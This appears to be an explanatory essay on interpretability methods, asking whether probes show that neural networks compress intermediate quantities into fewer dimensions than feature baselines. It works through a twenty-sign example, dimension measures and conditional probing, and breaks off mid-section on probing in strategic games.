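# Whether learned representations compress intermediate computation into fewer dimensions than feature baselines

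## What does it mean to say that a network compresses its computation?

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are called its activations. Researchers treat them as a vector, a point in a space with one axis per number, and call this vector the layer's representation of the input. In a large language model, this space has thousands of axes. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, but nobody specifies what any single activation should represent.

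An intermediate quantity is a value computed from the input that makes the output easier to compute, such as the running total in a long addition. Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026), in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, make this exact by representing the function to be learned as a graph without loops. The bottom nodes are the input coordinates, every other node applies a small local function to the values of its parents, and the last node gives the output. The values at the nodes in between are the intermediate quantities. They train networks only on inputs and outputs, and keep the intermediate values for checking afterwards. They note that several graphs can represent the same function, so a network may solve the task without computing the intermediate quantities that the experimenter had in mind.

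To look for such a quantity, researchers train a probe. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) defines a probe as a supervised model that finds the best mapping from activations to target features, under constraints on the form of the mapping. The target features are defined independently of the network. The experimenter freezes the network, runs many inputs through it, records the activations at one layer, fits the probe on some of the inputs and scores it on the others. A linear probe may use only a weighted sum of the activations. For numerical targets the usual score is R-squared, the share of the target's variance that the prediction accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains why researchers prefer linear probes. If a quantity lies along one direction of the activation space, a later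 layer can pick it up by projecting onto that direction, which is the kind of operation layers already perform.

Layer-by-layer probing owes much to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They attached a separate linear classifier to each of many layers and compared these probes to thermometers, because they take measurements in many places without changing what they measure. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the probes' error on photographs from 1,000 classes fell almost steadily from 0.99 at the raw input to 0.31 at the deepest block they probed. Training directly pushed only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, so the improvement across earlier layers was a by-product. High dimensionality was already a problem in a second network, Inception v3, where some probe positions had over 200,000 features. Alain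 and Bengio gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen features and acknowledged that they had no simple, fair solution.

A probe's score means little without a simpler baseline to compare it with. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examines how to predict whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will fail. A predictor given only each task's difficulty, not the attempt itself, ranked failures above successes with a score of up to 0.945, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When comparing attempts at the same task, it did no better than chance. A monitor with a similar overall score might be detecting only task difficulty.

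A feature baseline is an explicit list of features, computed from the input without the trained network, that the experimenter gives to the same kind of probe that is used on the representation. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) write the usual comparison as Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B), the probe's performance on the representation φ(X) minus its performance on the baseline B.

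Current work on language models follows the same plan. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) takes its intermediate quantity, the belief state, from hidden Markov models, which are processes that move randomly among hidden states and emit symbols. The belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states after seeing the symbols so far. Linear probes recover it from the activations of off-the-shelf models with a higher R-squared than the controls. One control tests whether the model tracks only the probabilities of the next symbol. For one of the processes, Mess3, those probabilities and the belief state are linear functions of each other, so a linear probe cannot distinguish them, and the R-squared is no higher than this control's.

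### The inference

Suppose now that the activations match the baseline and do it with fewer numbers. A tempting argument runs:

1. A probe on d dimensions of a network's activations predicts a target as well as the same kind of probe on a baseline of D features.
2. d is smaller than D.
3. So the network has computed the intermediate quantity and packed it into fewer dimensions than the features need.

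This conclusion is appealing because someone matching the network's predictive power by hand would need D columns, so the gap between D and d seems to measure computation that the network has done. If the conclusion holds, the network encodes the quantity in fewer dimensions than the baseline needs to predict it equally well.

The scores do not always match. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) had a language model choose between two branches of a small symbolic graph, then tried to decode a state on the branch the model did not choose. The probe read 5,376-dimensional activations through a rank-8 bottleneck. It identified the right state in both members of a matched pair 2.0% of the time, while a baseline using seven text features and the model's own choice did so 19.5% of the time. As Sion stresses, this is a failure of one probe, and it does not show that the activations lacked the information.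 But without matching scores, the result cannot support an inference that the network compresses its computation.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) coined the phrase "compressed computation" for something different, a network that performs more computations than it has neurons. In its toy model, 50 neurons appear to compute 100 functions, each of which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the model's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs, and the advantage vanished when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then obtained what looks like genuine compressed computation by removing the mixing and penalising large errors more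 heavily in training. That dispute is about how many functions a set of neurons can compute, while the inference above is about how many dimensions one computed value takes up, and the answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other.

### Twenty signs

An example small enough to solve by hand shows where the inference is weak. Let the input be 20 numbers, x1 to x20, each +1 or −1 by an independent fair coin flip, and let the target be

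y = x1x2 + x3x4 + ... + x19x20.

Each of the ten products is +1 or −1 with equal chance. So y has mean 0 and variance 10, and it can take eleven values, from −10 to 10 in steps of 2.

The best linear probe on the 20 inputs has an R-squared of 0, even though the inputs determine y completely. Because the inputs are independent of one another, an input can help the probe only if it correlates with y, and none does. For example, the product of x1 and x1x2 is x2, because x1 squared is always 1, and x2 averages to zero. The product of x1 and x3x4 is a product of three independent signs, which also averages to zero. The same is true for every input and every term, so the best weights are all zero and the probe always predicts 0.

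The next baseline contains all 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairwise products. With enough examples to fit 190 weights, the probe puts a weight of 1 on the ten products that occur in y and 0 on the other 180, so R-squared is 1.

A small network can compute y using the identity x1x2 = |x1 + x2| − 1, which holds when x1 and x2 are each 1 or −1. If the signs agree, the sum is 2 or −2 and the result is 1. If they disagree, the sum is 0 and the result is −1. Two neurons that replace negative numbers with zero can produce the absolute value of u, one taking u as input and the other −u, when their outputs are added. The ten pairs therefore take 20 neurons in the first hidden layer. One neuron in the second hidden layer adds all their outputs, which gives y + 10. A linear probe on that neuron subtracts the 10 and reaches an R-squared of 1.

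The baseline had 190 columns and the hidden layer has one direction, so by this inference the compression is 190 to 1. But an analyst who knew which pairs matter would have listed only the ten right products, which also reach an R-squared of 1 (leaving one out lowers it to 0.9), and the compression would then be 10 to 1. An analyst who thought of listing y itself would find no compression. The network is the same in all three cases, so the ratio changes only with how much the analyst knew in advance. Most of the 190 columns are there because the analyst didn't know which pairs matter, but the same list would also work for any other weighted sum of pairwise products, whereas the network's one direction works only for y.

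The probe that the analyst fits to the 190 products also ends in a single weighted sum, which is one direction in a 190-dimensional space. Comparing the baseline's full width with only the direction that carries the network's answer produces a large ratio almost by construction.

### No layer adds information

In the standard sense of information, the hidden layer contains nothing about y that the inputs lack, even though the scores are 1 and 0. By the data processing inequality, if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z carries at most as much information about X as Y does. *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, a 2017 introduction to the subject, notes that processing can make computations tractable and reduce the impact of noise, but cannot "create information out of thin air". This limit applies to the hidden layer because the activations of a deterministic network are a function of its input.

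In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved a theorem about BERT, a language model then widely used for probing. BERT's representation of a sentence holds no more information about its grammar than the sentence does, and exactly as much if no two sentences share a representation. They concluded that, by this measure, searching for syntax in such representations is nearly pointless, and that researchers should instead define how easily syntax can be extracted.

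Hewitt and colleagues drew a more positive lesson from the same inequality. An encrypted document and its plain text carry the same information about the document's topic, but the plain text is easier to use because it has already been decrypted. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) builds on this idea by measuring only the information that a restricted family of predictors can extract. By this measure, computation can create usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) gives the example of a model that learns more easily from embeddings (vectors that a trained network assigns to words) than from raw word sequences, although the embeddings contain no new information. Alain and Bengio illustrated the point with a picture of a lion beside the same picture as a dump of hexadecimal digits, from which a viewer would not recognize the lion in time to escape.

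The twenty signs are an example of this. The inputs and the second hidden layer each determine y, so by the ordinary measure both contain all the information about y. The difference between an R-squared of 0 and an R-squared of 1 comes entirely from the format of that information. A claim that the network has compressed its computation therefore has to be about format and economy.

### Four claims under one word

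Even as a claim about format, "compression" can mean several things. The table gives three measurements for each of several ways to represent the twenty signs, or something computed from them. The dimensions are the number of independent directions in which the vector varies, though other ways of counting can give different results. The bits are how much of the input's original 20 bits one could still recover from the vector.

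| What the vector holds | R-squared of a linear probe for y | Dimensions | Bits of the input kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 signs | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| The 20 signs written as one binary number | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| All 190 pairwise products | 1 | 190 | 19 |
| The ten right products | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| The first hidden layer (20 neurons) | 1 | 20 | 15 |
| The second hidden layer (y + 10) | 1 | 1 | about 2.7 |
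| The 20 signs with y alongside | 1 | 21 | 20 |

One claim is that the quantity is easy to read out. A probe's score directly measures only this, and the 190 products pass as well as the hidden layers do, even though they aren't compressed. How easy the quantity is to read out also depends on the probe. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* points out that a nonlinear probe may succeed because it does the remaining computation itself. In the paper's extreme example, GPT-3, trained as a "probe" on only the input tokens, could find almost any feature, whether or not the network under study represents it.

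Whether the quantity occupies few dimensions is a separate question, and a small dimension is interesting only if the quantity is also easy to read out. The binary number packs the entire input into one dimension, yet a linear probe cannot extract y from it. Hewitt and colleagues give a similar example from language, a code that assigns every sentence its own integer, which is as informative as BERT and useless in practice. Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, measured dimension and ease of readout together five years before Alain and Bengio. At each layer they applied a fixed nonlinear transformation to the representation, kept the d components with the most variance, fitted a linear model to those alone, and plotted its error against d. They found that simpler models became more accurate at deeper layers of trained networks.

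A third possible meaning is that the network has discarded the rest of the input. In both of the last two rows of the table, a probe can recover y perfectly from a single direction, but one vector has lost most of the input and the other has lost none of it. A compact encoding therefore doesn't require discarding anything. Montavon and colleagues similarly distinguished a mapping that lowers the error at every d from one that concentrates the relevant information in the leading components while losing some of it. They put lossy feature extractors in the second group.

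Finally, the entries in the table don't show whether the network uses the compact code. If the neuron that holds y + 10 had outgoing weights of zero and the network reached its output by some other route, every probe score, dimension count and bit count for that layer would be the same, even though the neuron had no effect on the output. Zhou and colleagues state that linear decodability does not establish use, and they add an intervention. They replace the part of the activations that seems to carry an intermediate value with the corresponding part from a different input, then compare the network's new output with what the target function would give if only that value had changed. In their networks with learned wiring, where training decides which neurons connect as well as how strongly, the intermediate values were easier to decode than in ordinary dense networks, and the outputs after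 the swap agreed better with the target function.

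## How are the dimensions of a representation counted?

The table for the twenty signs gives the number of independent directions in which each vector varies. Researchers also use several other counts, and the results can differ by a factor of ten on the same activations. A claim that the network needs d dimensions and the baseline needs D therefore means little unless the experimenter names the count and uses it for both.

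The crudest count is the width, the number of coordinates in the activation vector. The network's designer sets the width before training, so it doesn't measure anything the network has learned. A layer of 4,096 neurons has width 4,096 even if all of them always output the same number.

### Straight directions

Three of the counts start from the covariance matrix. The experimenter runs N inputs through the network, subtracts each neuron's average activation, and computes how strongly every pair of neurons varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the principal components, which are perpendicular directions in activation space. Each component's eigenvalue λ is the variance of the activations along it, and the components are ordered from largest λ to smallest.

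The linear rank is the number of eigenvalues above zero. It is exact, but a little noise in every direction raises it to the full width of the representation. It also can't exceed N − 1, where N is the number of inputs, so a small sample produces a low rank regardless of the network.

A less strict count is the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance. The experimenter adds up the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and stops when the sum reaches 95% of the total. The 95% threshold is a convention, and using 90% or 99% instead can give a very different number.

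The participation ratio needs no threshold:

PR = (λ1 + λ2 + ...)² / (λ1² + λ2² + ...)

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly D. If one eigenvalue is far larger than the others, the ratio is close to 1. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that a tiny extra eigenvalue raises the rank by one but hardly changes the participation ratio, which never exceeds the rank. They cite earlier work in which the number of leading components given by the ratio typically accounts for 70–80% of the variance, so the ratio usually gives a lower count than the 95% rule.

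The measured participation ratio is also too low when there are few inputs. If the experimenter records every neuron, Chun and colleagues' approximation reduces to 1/measured ≈ 1/N + 1/true, where N is the number of inputs. A representation with a true participation ratio of 100, measured on 100 inputs, would come out at about 50. Their corrected estimator removes most of this bias by averaging only over combinations of distinct inputs.

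### Curved surfaces

Suppose a layer represents an angle θ by eight numbers: the cosine and sine of θ, 2θ, 3θ and 4θ. If all angles are equally likely, each number has variance 1/2 and no two are correlated, so the covariance matrix has eight equal eigenvalues. The rank and the participation ratio are therefore both 8. The 95% rule also gives 8, since seven components explain only 87.5% of the variance. But θ alone determines all eight numbers, so the activations lie on a closed curve in eight-dimensional space, and their intrinsic dimension is 1.

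Principal component analysis cannot measure this number because its components are straight. *Unsupervised learning universal critical behavior via the intrinsic dimension* (2020), a physics paper on phase transitions, makes the same point about methods that project data onto a subspace, and uses distances between neighbouring points instead. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced its method, TwoNN ("two nearest neighbours"), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017).

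The idea is that in d dimensions the volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius. Take one data point, and let r1 and r2 be the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Consider the ball that reaches out to the first neighbour and the shell between the first and the second. If the points are evenly spread nearby, the volumes of the ball and the shell are independent draws from the same exponential distribution. How densely the points are packed affects both volumes equally and drops out of their ratio, which is μ^d − 1, where μ = r2/r1. It follows that the share of points whose μ lies below a given value is

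F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d).

On a curve, half of the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest, compared with about one point in a thousand in ten dimensions.

To estimate d, the experimenter computes μ for every point, sorts the N values, and assigns F = i/N to the i-th smallest. Since −log(1 − F) = d × log μ, plotting the left side against log μ should give a straight line through the origin with slope d. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) restates these formulas for activations. Facco and colleagues drop the 10% of points with the largest μ, because a few outliers can tilt the line. With 2,500 points, they measured 2.01 for a Swiss roll (a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions) and 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube. For a 20-dimensional cloud with extreme outliers, they got 22.16, compared with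 6.05 before dropping any points.

Noise is a harder problem. When they added slight noise in 20 directions to a flat sheet, the estimate stayed at 2 for samples of around 1,000 points, then rose as they added more points. Neighbours are closer together in a denser sample, and at short range most of the distance between them is noise. Chun and colleagues likewise found that TwoNN greatly overestimated the dimension of noisy synthetic data. The method also assumes continuous data, so it fails for the twenty signs. With all 2^20 combinations in the dataset, each point has 20 nearest neighbours at the same distance, so μ is 1 everywhere and there is no slope to fit.

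### Where the counts disagree

The table applies the counts to four small cases. In the last three, the underlying variables follow normal distributions. The last column gives the true intrinsic dimension, which the TwoNN estimate approaches only with enough points.

| What the vector holds | Width | Rank | Components for 95% | Participation ratio | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
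| An angle in four harmonics | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| One direction of variance 9, ten of variance 0.1 | 11 | 11 | 6 | 1.2 | 11 |
| 15 features, each pair correlated at 0.5 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 3.3 | 15 |
| All 190 pairwise products of 20 independent inputs | 190 | 190 | 181 | 190 | 20 |

In the second row the eigenvalues sum to 10 and their squares to 81.1, so the participation ratio is 100/81.1, or about 1.2. The intermediate quantity might still lie along one of the ten weak directions, even though a ratio this low suggests that the representation is practically one-dimensional. Keeping only the strongest component would then retain 90% of the variance but predict the quantity with an R-squared of 0. Keeping six components, as the 95% rule does, can also lose information about it. Because the ten weak eigenvalues are equal, the choice of the other five directions is arbitrary, and on average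 they preserve half of the quantity's variance. A linear probe on all 11 coordinates recovers the quantity perfectly, since a large weight makes up for a small variance, unless noise obscures the signal or the training penalises large weights.

The participation ratio also depends on the units of the coordinates. If each direction in the second row is its own coordinate, dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation makes all the eigenvalues 1 and raises the participation ratio from 1.2 to 11, without adding any information. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares survey answers from people with answers that two language models generated in their place. It standardises in this way, computing the participation ratio of 15 answers from their correlations, because the total variance differed between the sources. Activations and hand-made features also differ in scale, often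 much more than survey answers do, and one unstandardised column measured in thousands can push a baseline's participation ratio close to 1.

Every count in the table applies to a feature baseline too. The baseline's width is its number of columns, which can greatly overstate its effective dimension when features overlap in content. If D standardised features all correlate with one another at r, the participation ratio is D / (1 + (D − 1)r²). At r = 0.5, this is 3.3 for 15 features and only 3.9 for 190. A network layer that matched those 190 columns with an effective dimension of 4 would have compressed nothing by this measure. The caveat about weak directions also applies, because the differences between correlated features lie in the directions with small eigenvalues, and the target may depend on those differences.

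The last row has no correlated columns, yet 20 numbers still determine all 190. The output of a smooth function can't have a higher intrinsic dimension than its input, whether an analyst wrote the function or a network learned it. Comparing the intrinsic dimension of the activations with the baseline's column count would therefore make almost any network appear to compress impressively.

### The dimension that one target needs

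These counts all describe the whole representation, but a claim that an encoding is compact concerns one intermediate quantity, the target. For example, the twenty signs and y together occupy 21 dimensions, although y takes up only one of them. A representation with a participation ratio of 1.2 may not contain y at all. The counts for separate targets also may not add up to the count for the whole, because a network can store more features than it has dimensions by using slightly overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

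The relevant count is the smallest k for which a probe can score within a set tolerance of its score on the full activations when they are projected onto some k-dimensional subspace. The experimenter first fixes the type of probe and the tolerance.

When a linear probe predicts a single number, the dimension count is always 1, because the probe's weighted sum defines a single direction. This is true for both the 190 products and a hidden layer, so finding that a running total "lies along one direction" is not evidence of compression. The count becomes informative when the target has several components, when the probe is nonlinear, or when the experimenter has to choose the subspace from a restricted list.

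Dimensions are easiest to count when the target has several components. A belief over four hidden states has three free numbers, since the probabilities sum to 1, so a linear probe for it uses at most three directions and may need fewer. To find how many are needed, reduced rank regression constrains the matrix of probe weights to rank r and raises r until the score on new inputs stops improving. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial on predicting the activity of one brain area from another, describes a case in which the best rank is 10 but two directions carry most of the predictive information. It suggests applying the participation ratio to the predictable variance alone, so that the ratio measures dimensionality for one target instead of for the whole representation.

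The twenty signs illustrate the nonlinear case. A probe that can square and multiply its inputs needs ten directions on the raw inputs, x1 + x2, x3 + x4 and so on, because y equals half the sum of their squares, minus 10. Nine directions are not enough. On the second hidden layer, the same probe needs one. This 10-to-1 difference doesn't depend on how many feature columns an analyst chose to list, but it does depend on the kind of probe.

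### Choosing from a fixed list of directions

In the third case, the experimenter chooses the candidate directions without looking at the target. Montavon, Braun and Müller did this when they plotted error against the number of leading components. The neurons themselves can also serve as the candidate directions.

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, looked for the set of k neurons, out of the 768 in BERT's output, that best predicts a grammatical property such as verb tense. They call this intrinsic probing because it examines how a representation encodes the property, as well as whether it does. There are too many subsets to try them all, so they build the set greedily, at each step adding the neuron that most improves the probe's predictions on held-out words.

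Even this is too slow with an ordinary probe, because each candidate subset requires training a new one, and picking 50 neurons means training about 38,000 probes. They instead fit one multivariate normal distribution to the activations for each value of the property, for example one for past tense and one for present, and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each value. To remove a neuron from this probe, they delete its entry from the mean and its row and column from the covariance matrix, so they need to train only once to test every subset. Across 36 languages, about 35 of the 768 neurons were enough on average to capture a reasonable amount of the information, and further neurons added little. For English tense, two neurons largely separated past from present.

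This probe does badly when activations are far from normally distributed. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with a linear classifier trained on random subsets of neurons, with the others set to zero, so that one set of weights works for whichever neurons remain. The subset is the latent variable, which means that the model treats it as unobserved and averages over the possible subsets. Training also adjusts how often each neuron is drawn. The final selection is greedy, as before. On 29 combinations of language and property, the new probe generally extracted more information than the two earlier methods. Some combinations needed more neurons than others.

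Both methods count along the neuron axes, so rotating the space can greatly change the result. Suppose 768 neurons vary independently with equal variance and the target is the activation of the first, so that one neuron is enough to predict it. If the space is rotated so that the target becomes the sum of all the activations divided by the square root of 768, a linear probe on any k neurons has an R-squared of k/768. With 35 neurons it is less than 0.05, and reaching 0.95 takes 730. The rotation doesn't change the R-squared of a linear probe on the full vector, which is 1, or the representation's rank, participation ratio or intrinsic dimension.

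Whether neurons are sensible axes depends on the layer. If the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, rotating the activations would change its output, so the individual coordinates have some special status. But if later layers only take weighted sums of the coordinates, one can rotate the activations and adjust the next weights to match, which changes the number of neurons counted without changing the network's outputs. The figure of 35 is best read as an upper limit, because 35 neurons span a 35-dimensional subspace, and a smaller subspace that isn't aligned with individual neurons might work as well.

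### Dimension across the layers of language models

Most published dimension counts for language models describe whole representations. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) used 20-word excerpts to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the last word's activations at each layer of five models of width 4,096. To limit the effect of noise, it used an extension of TwoNN that compares the k-th and 2k-th neighbours, choosing a k around which the estimate was stable. The dimension was in the tens throughout. In four of the models, a peak began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20, and in the fifth, OPT, the peak came later. Randomly shuffled text produced no such peak.

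Later work has largely reproduced the shape. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports TwoNN peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models whose widths run from 768 to 2,048, or 1–3% of the width. The peaks are strikingly similar, but they are at the edge of the range Facco and colleagues tested, which went up to 20 dimensions. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) found the mid-layer peak in models wider than 3,500, with a second peak near the end in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, read the peak as the stage at which a model builds abstract features. They found that layers with a higher intrinsic dimension generally predict human brain activity better, though linear estimates of dimension gave weaker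 results.

The pattern isn't universal. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found low intrinsic dimension in all 11 models it measured, but the profile across layers varied with the architecture. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite shape. It divides each eigenvalue by the total and computes the entropy of the resulting shares, which is low when a few directions dominate. This entropy dips in the middle layers of Pythia, stays high in BERT, and follows a flatter curve in Mamba, which is not a transformer.

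The choice of formula probably doesn't explain the conflict. The participation ratio belongs to the same family of measures as this entropy, and when Chun and colleagues applied it to Llama 3, it rose towards the middle layers and then fell. The conflict may instead arise because Skean and colleagues compared the words within a single prompt, while Chun and colleagues compared the last tokens of many sentences. The words of one text could move closer together in the same layers where different texts move apart. The models also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

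As the dimension rose towards its peak, the probes that Cheng and colleagues trained became worse at recovering the length of the input and the particular words in it, and better at detecting faulty syntax and odd meanings. Because some information became harder to read out as the dimension rose, the fall after the peak may not simply be compression, nor the rise before it the reverse. Across the 15 pairings of a model with a collection of texts, an earlier peak went with better next-word prediction, and a higher peak was weakly associated with it too (p = 0.09).

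A layer of width 4,096 can have an intrinsic dimension of 20 and still need more than 20 linear directions to hold its contents, just as the four harmonics need more than one. A profile of the whole layer can also miss the compression of an intermediate result. If a model compressed a running total from twenty directions into one at the layer where the overall dimension peaks, the curve might look the same.

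## Which features should the activations be compared with?

The experimenter still has to choose which features go into the baseline, even if dimensions are counted the same way on both sides. For the twenty signs, the baseline had 190 columns, ten or one, depending on what the analyst already knew, and the apparent compression changed with it. A higher score for the activations is evidence only against explanations that the baseline could have captured, so it makes sense to choose the features with a particular rival explanation in mind.

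### Kinds of baseline

The weakest baseline uses no features. It always predicts the most common answer, or the average if the target is a number. Beating it shows that the activations carry some usable information about the target, but the raw input might carry the same information.

A raw-input baseline gives the probe the same facts that the network received, written as numbers. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) uses one for simple two-player games, listing the payoffs and every move so far. If a linear probe does better on the activations than on this baseline, the activations aren't just a linear function of the input. The comparison doesn't show how much more the network has computed, because a linear probe on the raw input can fail to capture even a very simple nonlinear function, and a network with random weights also computes nonlinear functions.

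Surface text features describe the wording of a text without interpreting it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses eight of them for factual questions: the number of characters, words, capitalised words, digits and commas, whether the question names a year, which year it is, and whether the text ends in a question mark. TF-IDF is a longer list, with a column for each word and each pair of adjacent words, and gives more weight to those that are rare in the other questions. Comparing a probe with such features can rule out the explanation that it merely recognises topic or phrasing, but only for the aspects of topic and phrasing that the features capture. Kazei acknowledges that a hand-made list probably understates what a general text classifier could extract.

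A word embedding without context is the same vector wherever the word occurs, so "record" has one vector whether it is a noun or a verb. This baseline rules out the explanation that the target depends only on the word itself, but not that it depends on simple use of the neighbouring words. For example, a rule that checks for "the" just before "record" would identify many of the nouns. The experimenter could test for this by adding the previous word's embedding to the baseline. Word embeddings often come from the first layer of the network under study. Because these embeddings are learned, they aren't strictly a feature baseline, and the comparison measures what the later layers add.

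Hand-built domain features are the standard quantities that an expert on the task would write down. In a repeated game, one might be the share of rounds in which the opponent has played a particular action. If the activations score higher than these features, the features don't fully explain the result. A tie is harder to interpret, since the network may have computed the same quantities itself.

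Expansions need no such knowledge. The experimenter takes the raw inputs and adds every pairwise product, and perhaps the squares. This rules out pairwise interactions between inputs as the explanation, but not three-way interactions, ratios or thresholds. The number of products also grows quickly, since 100 inputs have 4,950 pairwise products and 161,700 three-way products.

### Lists that are too weak or too long

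A weak list of baseline features makes almost any nonlinear function of the input look like hidden computation. Suppose the target is whether two coin flips match. A linear probe on the two flips does no better than guessing, while one neuron that responds only to two heads is enough to lift the probe above chance, even though its computation is trivial. The size of the gap between the scores depends on how badly a linear function of the baseline features fits the target, so it doesn't measure how much computation the target requires.

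A padded list has the opposite effect, making the network look economical. The simplest way is redundancy. Copying each of ten useful columns ten times leaves the probe's score unchanged and multiplies the apparent compression by ten. Irrelevant columns do more harm, because they also lower the baseline's score. Take p independent, normally distributed features and fit an ordinary least-squares probe to n examples. If σ² is the part of the target's variance that the features can't explain, the expected squared error on new inputs is

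σ² × (n − 1) / (n − p − 1).

Suppose ten features explain half of the target's variance and the probe is fit on n = 1,000 examples. Its expected R-squared on new inputs is then 0.495. If the experimenter adds 490 features of pure noise, that falls to about 0. A network layer that only copied the ten useful features would easily beat this 500-feature baseline with one-fiftieth of its width.

Penalising large weights reduces the harm that extra columns do to the score, but those columns still inflate the width. An expansion may omit the ratio that the target depends on while also including thousands of unrelated products.

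### Separate scores and conditional gains

Comparing two scores raises a further problem, because the activations and the baseline may be good at different parts of the target. The theory of usable information, due to Xu and colleagues (2020), makes this precise. The experimenter first chooses a family V of allowed predictors, for example all linear ones. The uncertainty that remains about a target Y after seeing a representation R is

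H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(Y | R) over all predictors f in V,

where f(Y | R) is the probability that f gives to the true answer. The usable information is the drop in uncertainty that R brings:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R).

If V contains every possible function, this is mutual information, the ordinary measure of information. Hewitt and colleagues recommend treating V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the target, and choosing it for reasons outside the theory.

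If the score is the average log-probability of the right answer, the usual comparison of separate scores estimates

I_V(φ → Y) − I_V(B → Y) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | φ),

where φ is the representation and B the baseline. Conditional probing instead estimates

I_V(φ → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ).

Hewitt and colleagues measure what the activations add to a baseline by training two probes. The first takes the baseline and activations joined end to end, and the second takes the baseline joined to zeros. They subtract the second probe's score from the first's. Because the first probe already has the baseline, the activations only need to supply what the baseline lacks.

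Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* gives an example with parts of speech. A baseline that sees each word in isolation labels 75% of the words in a sentence correctly. It misses those used in a less common role, such as "record" as a verb when the noun is more frequent. A second representation holds the part of speech of only those words and is zero for all the others, so a probe on it scores 25%. Subtracting the baseline's score from this one gives −50 points, which looks like a failure. But a probe given both the baseline and the representation labels every word correctly, so the conditional gain is +25 points.

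Subtracting the first difference from the second leaves H_V(Y | φ) − H_V(Y | B, φ), which is how much adding the baseline to the activations improves prediction of Y. In theory this is never negative, because the probe family includes probes that don't use the extra columns.

Hewitt and colleagues applied both measures to ELMo, an older language model with a context-free embedding layer and two more layers. They used linear probes, with the embedding layer as the baseline. The table gives some of their results in bits.

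| Target | Separate scores, layer 1 | Separate scores, layer 2 | Conditional gain, layer 1 | Conditional gain, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 classes) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Layer 2 holds 0.04 bits less about part of speech than layer 1 by separate scores, but only 0.02 bits less by conditional gain. So about half of the apparent loss is information that was already available in the word itself. The effect is clearer in RoBERTa, a larger model with twelve layers above its embeddings. Its separate scores for part of speech decline in the later layers, but the conditional gain persists much deeper into the network. The choice of measure made no difference to the RoBERTa results for sentiment or for the names of people and places.

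The ELMo differences are small. In the sentiment row, the conditional gain at layer 1 is 0.01 bits below the difference in separate scores. In theory it can't be lower, so rounding or fitting the probes on limited data must introduce errors of about that size.

Showing that an encoding is compact requires both separate scores and conditional gains. We need separate scores to establish that the activations alone predict the target as well as the baseline does. But two sources could score equally while each gets a different half of the cases right. Measuring the conditional gain in both directions, meaning how much each source improves prediction when added to the other, would reveal this. If neither adds anything to the other, the probe can get the same information about the target from either, and it is fair to compare their dimensions.

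### A baseline for strategic play

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether language models work out hidden facts about a game before choosing a move. In their simplest games, two players repeatedly choose between actions A and B, and the prompt lists the payoffs and the history. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose, and trained linear probes for three targets. The first was the opponent's strategy, meaning the probability that the opponent plays A. The second was the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing theirs alone. The third was the opponent's type, meaning which of two opponents described in the prompt the model is facing.

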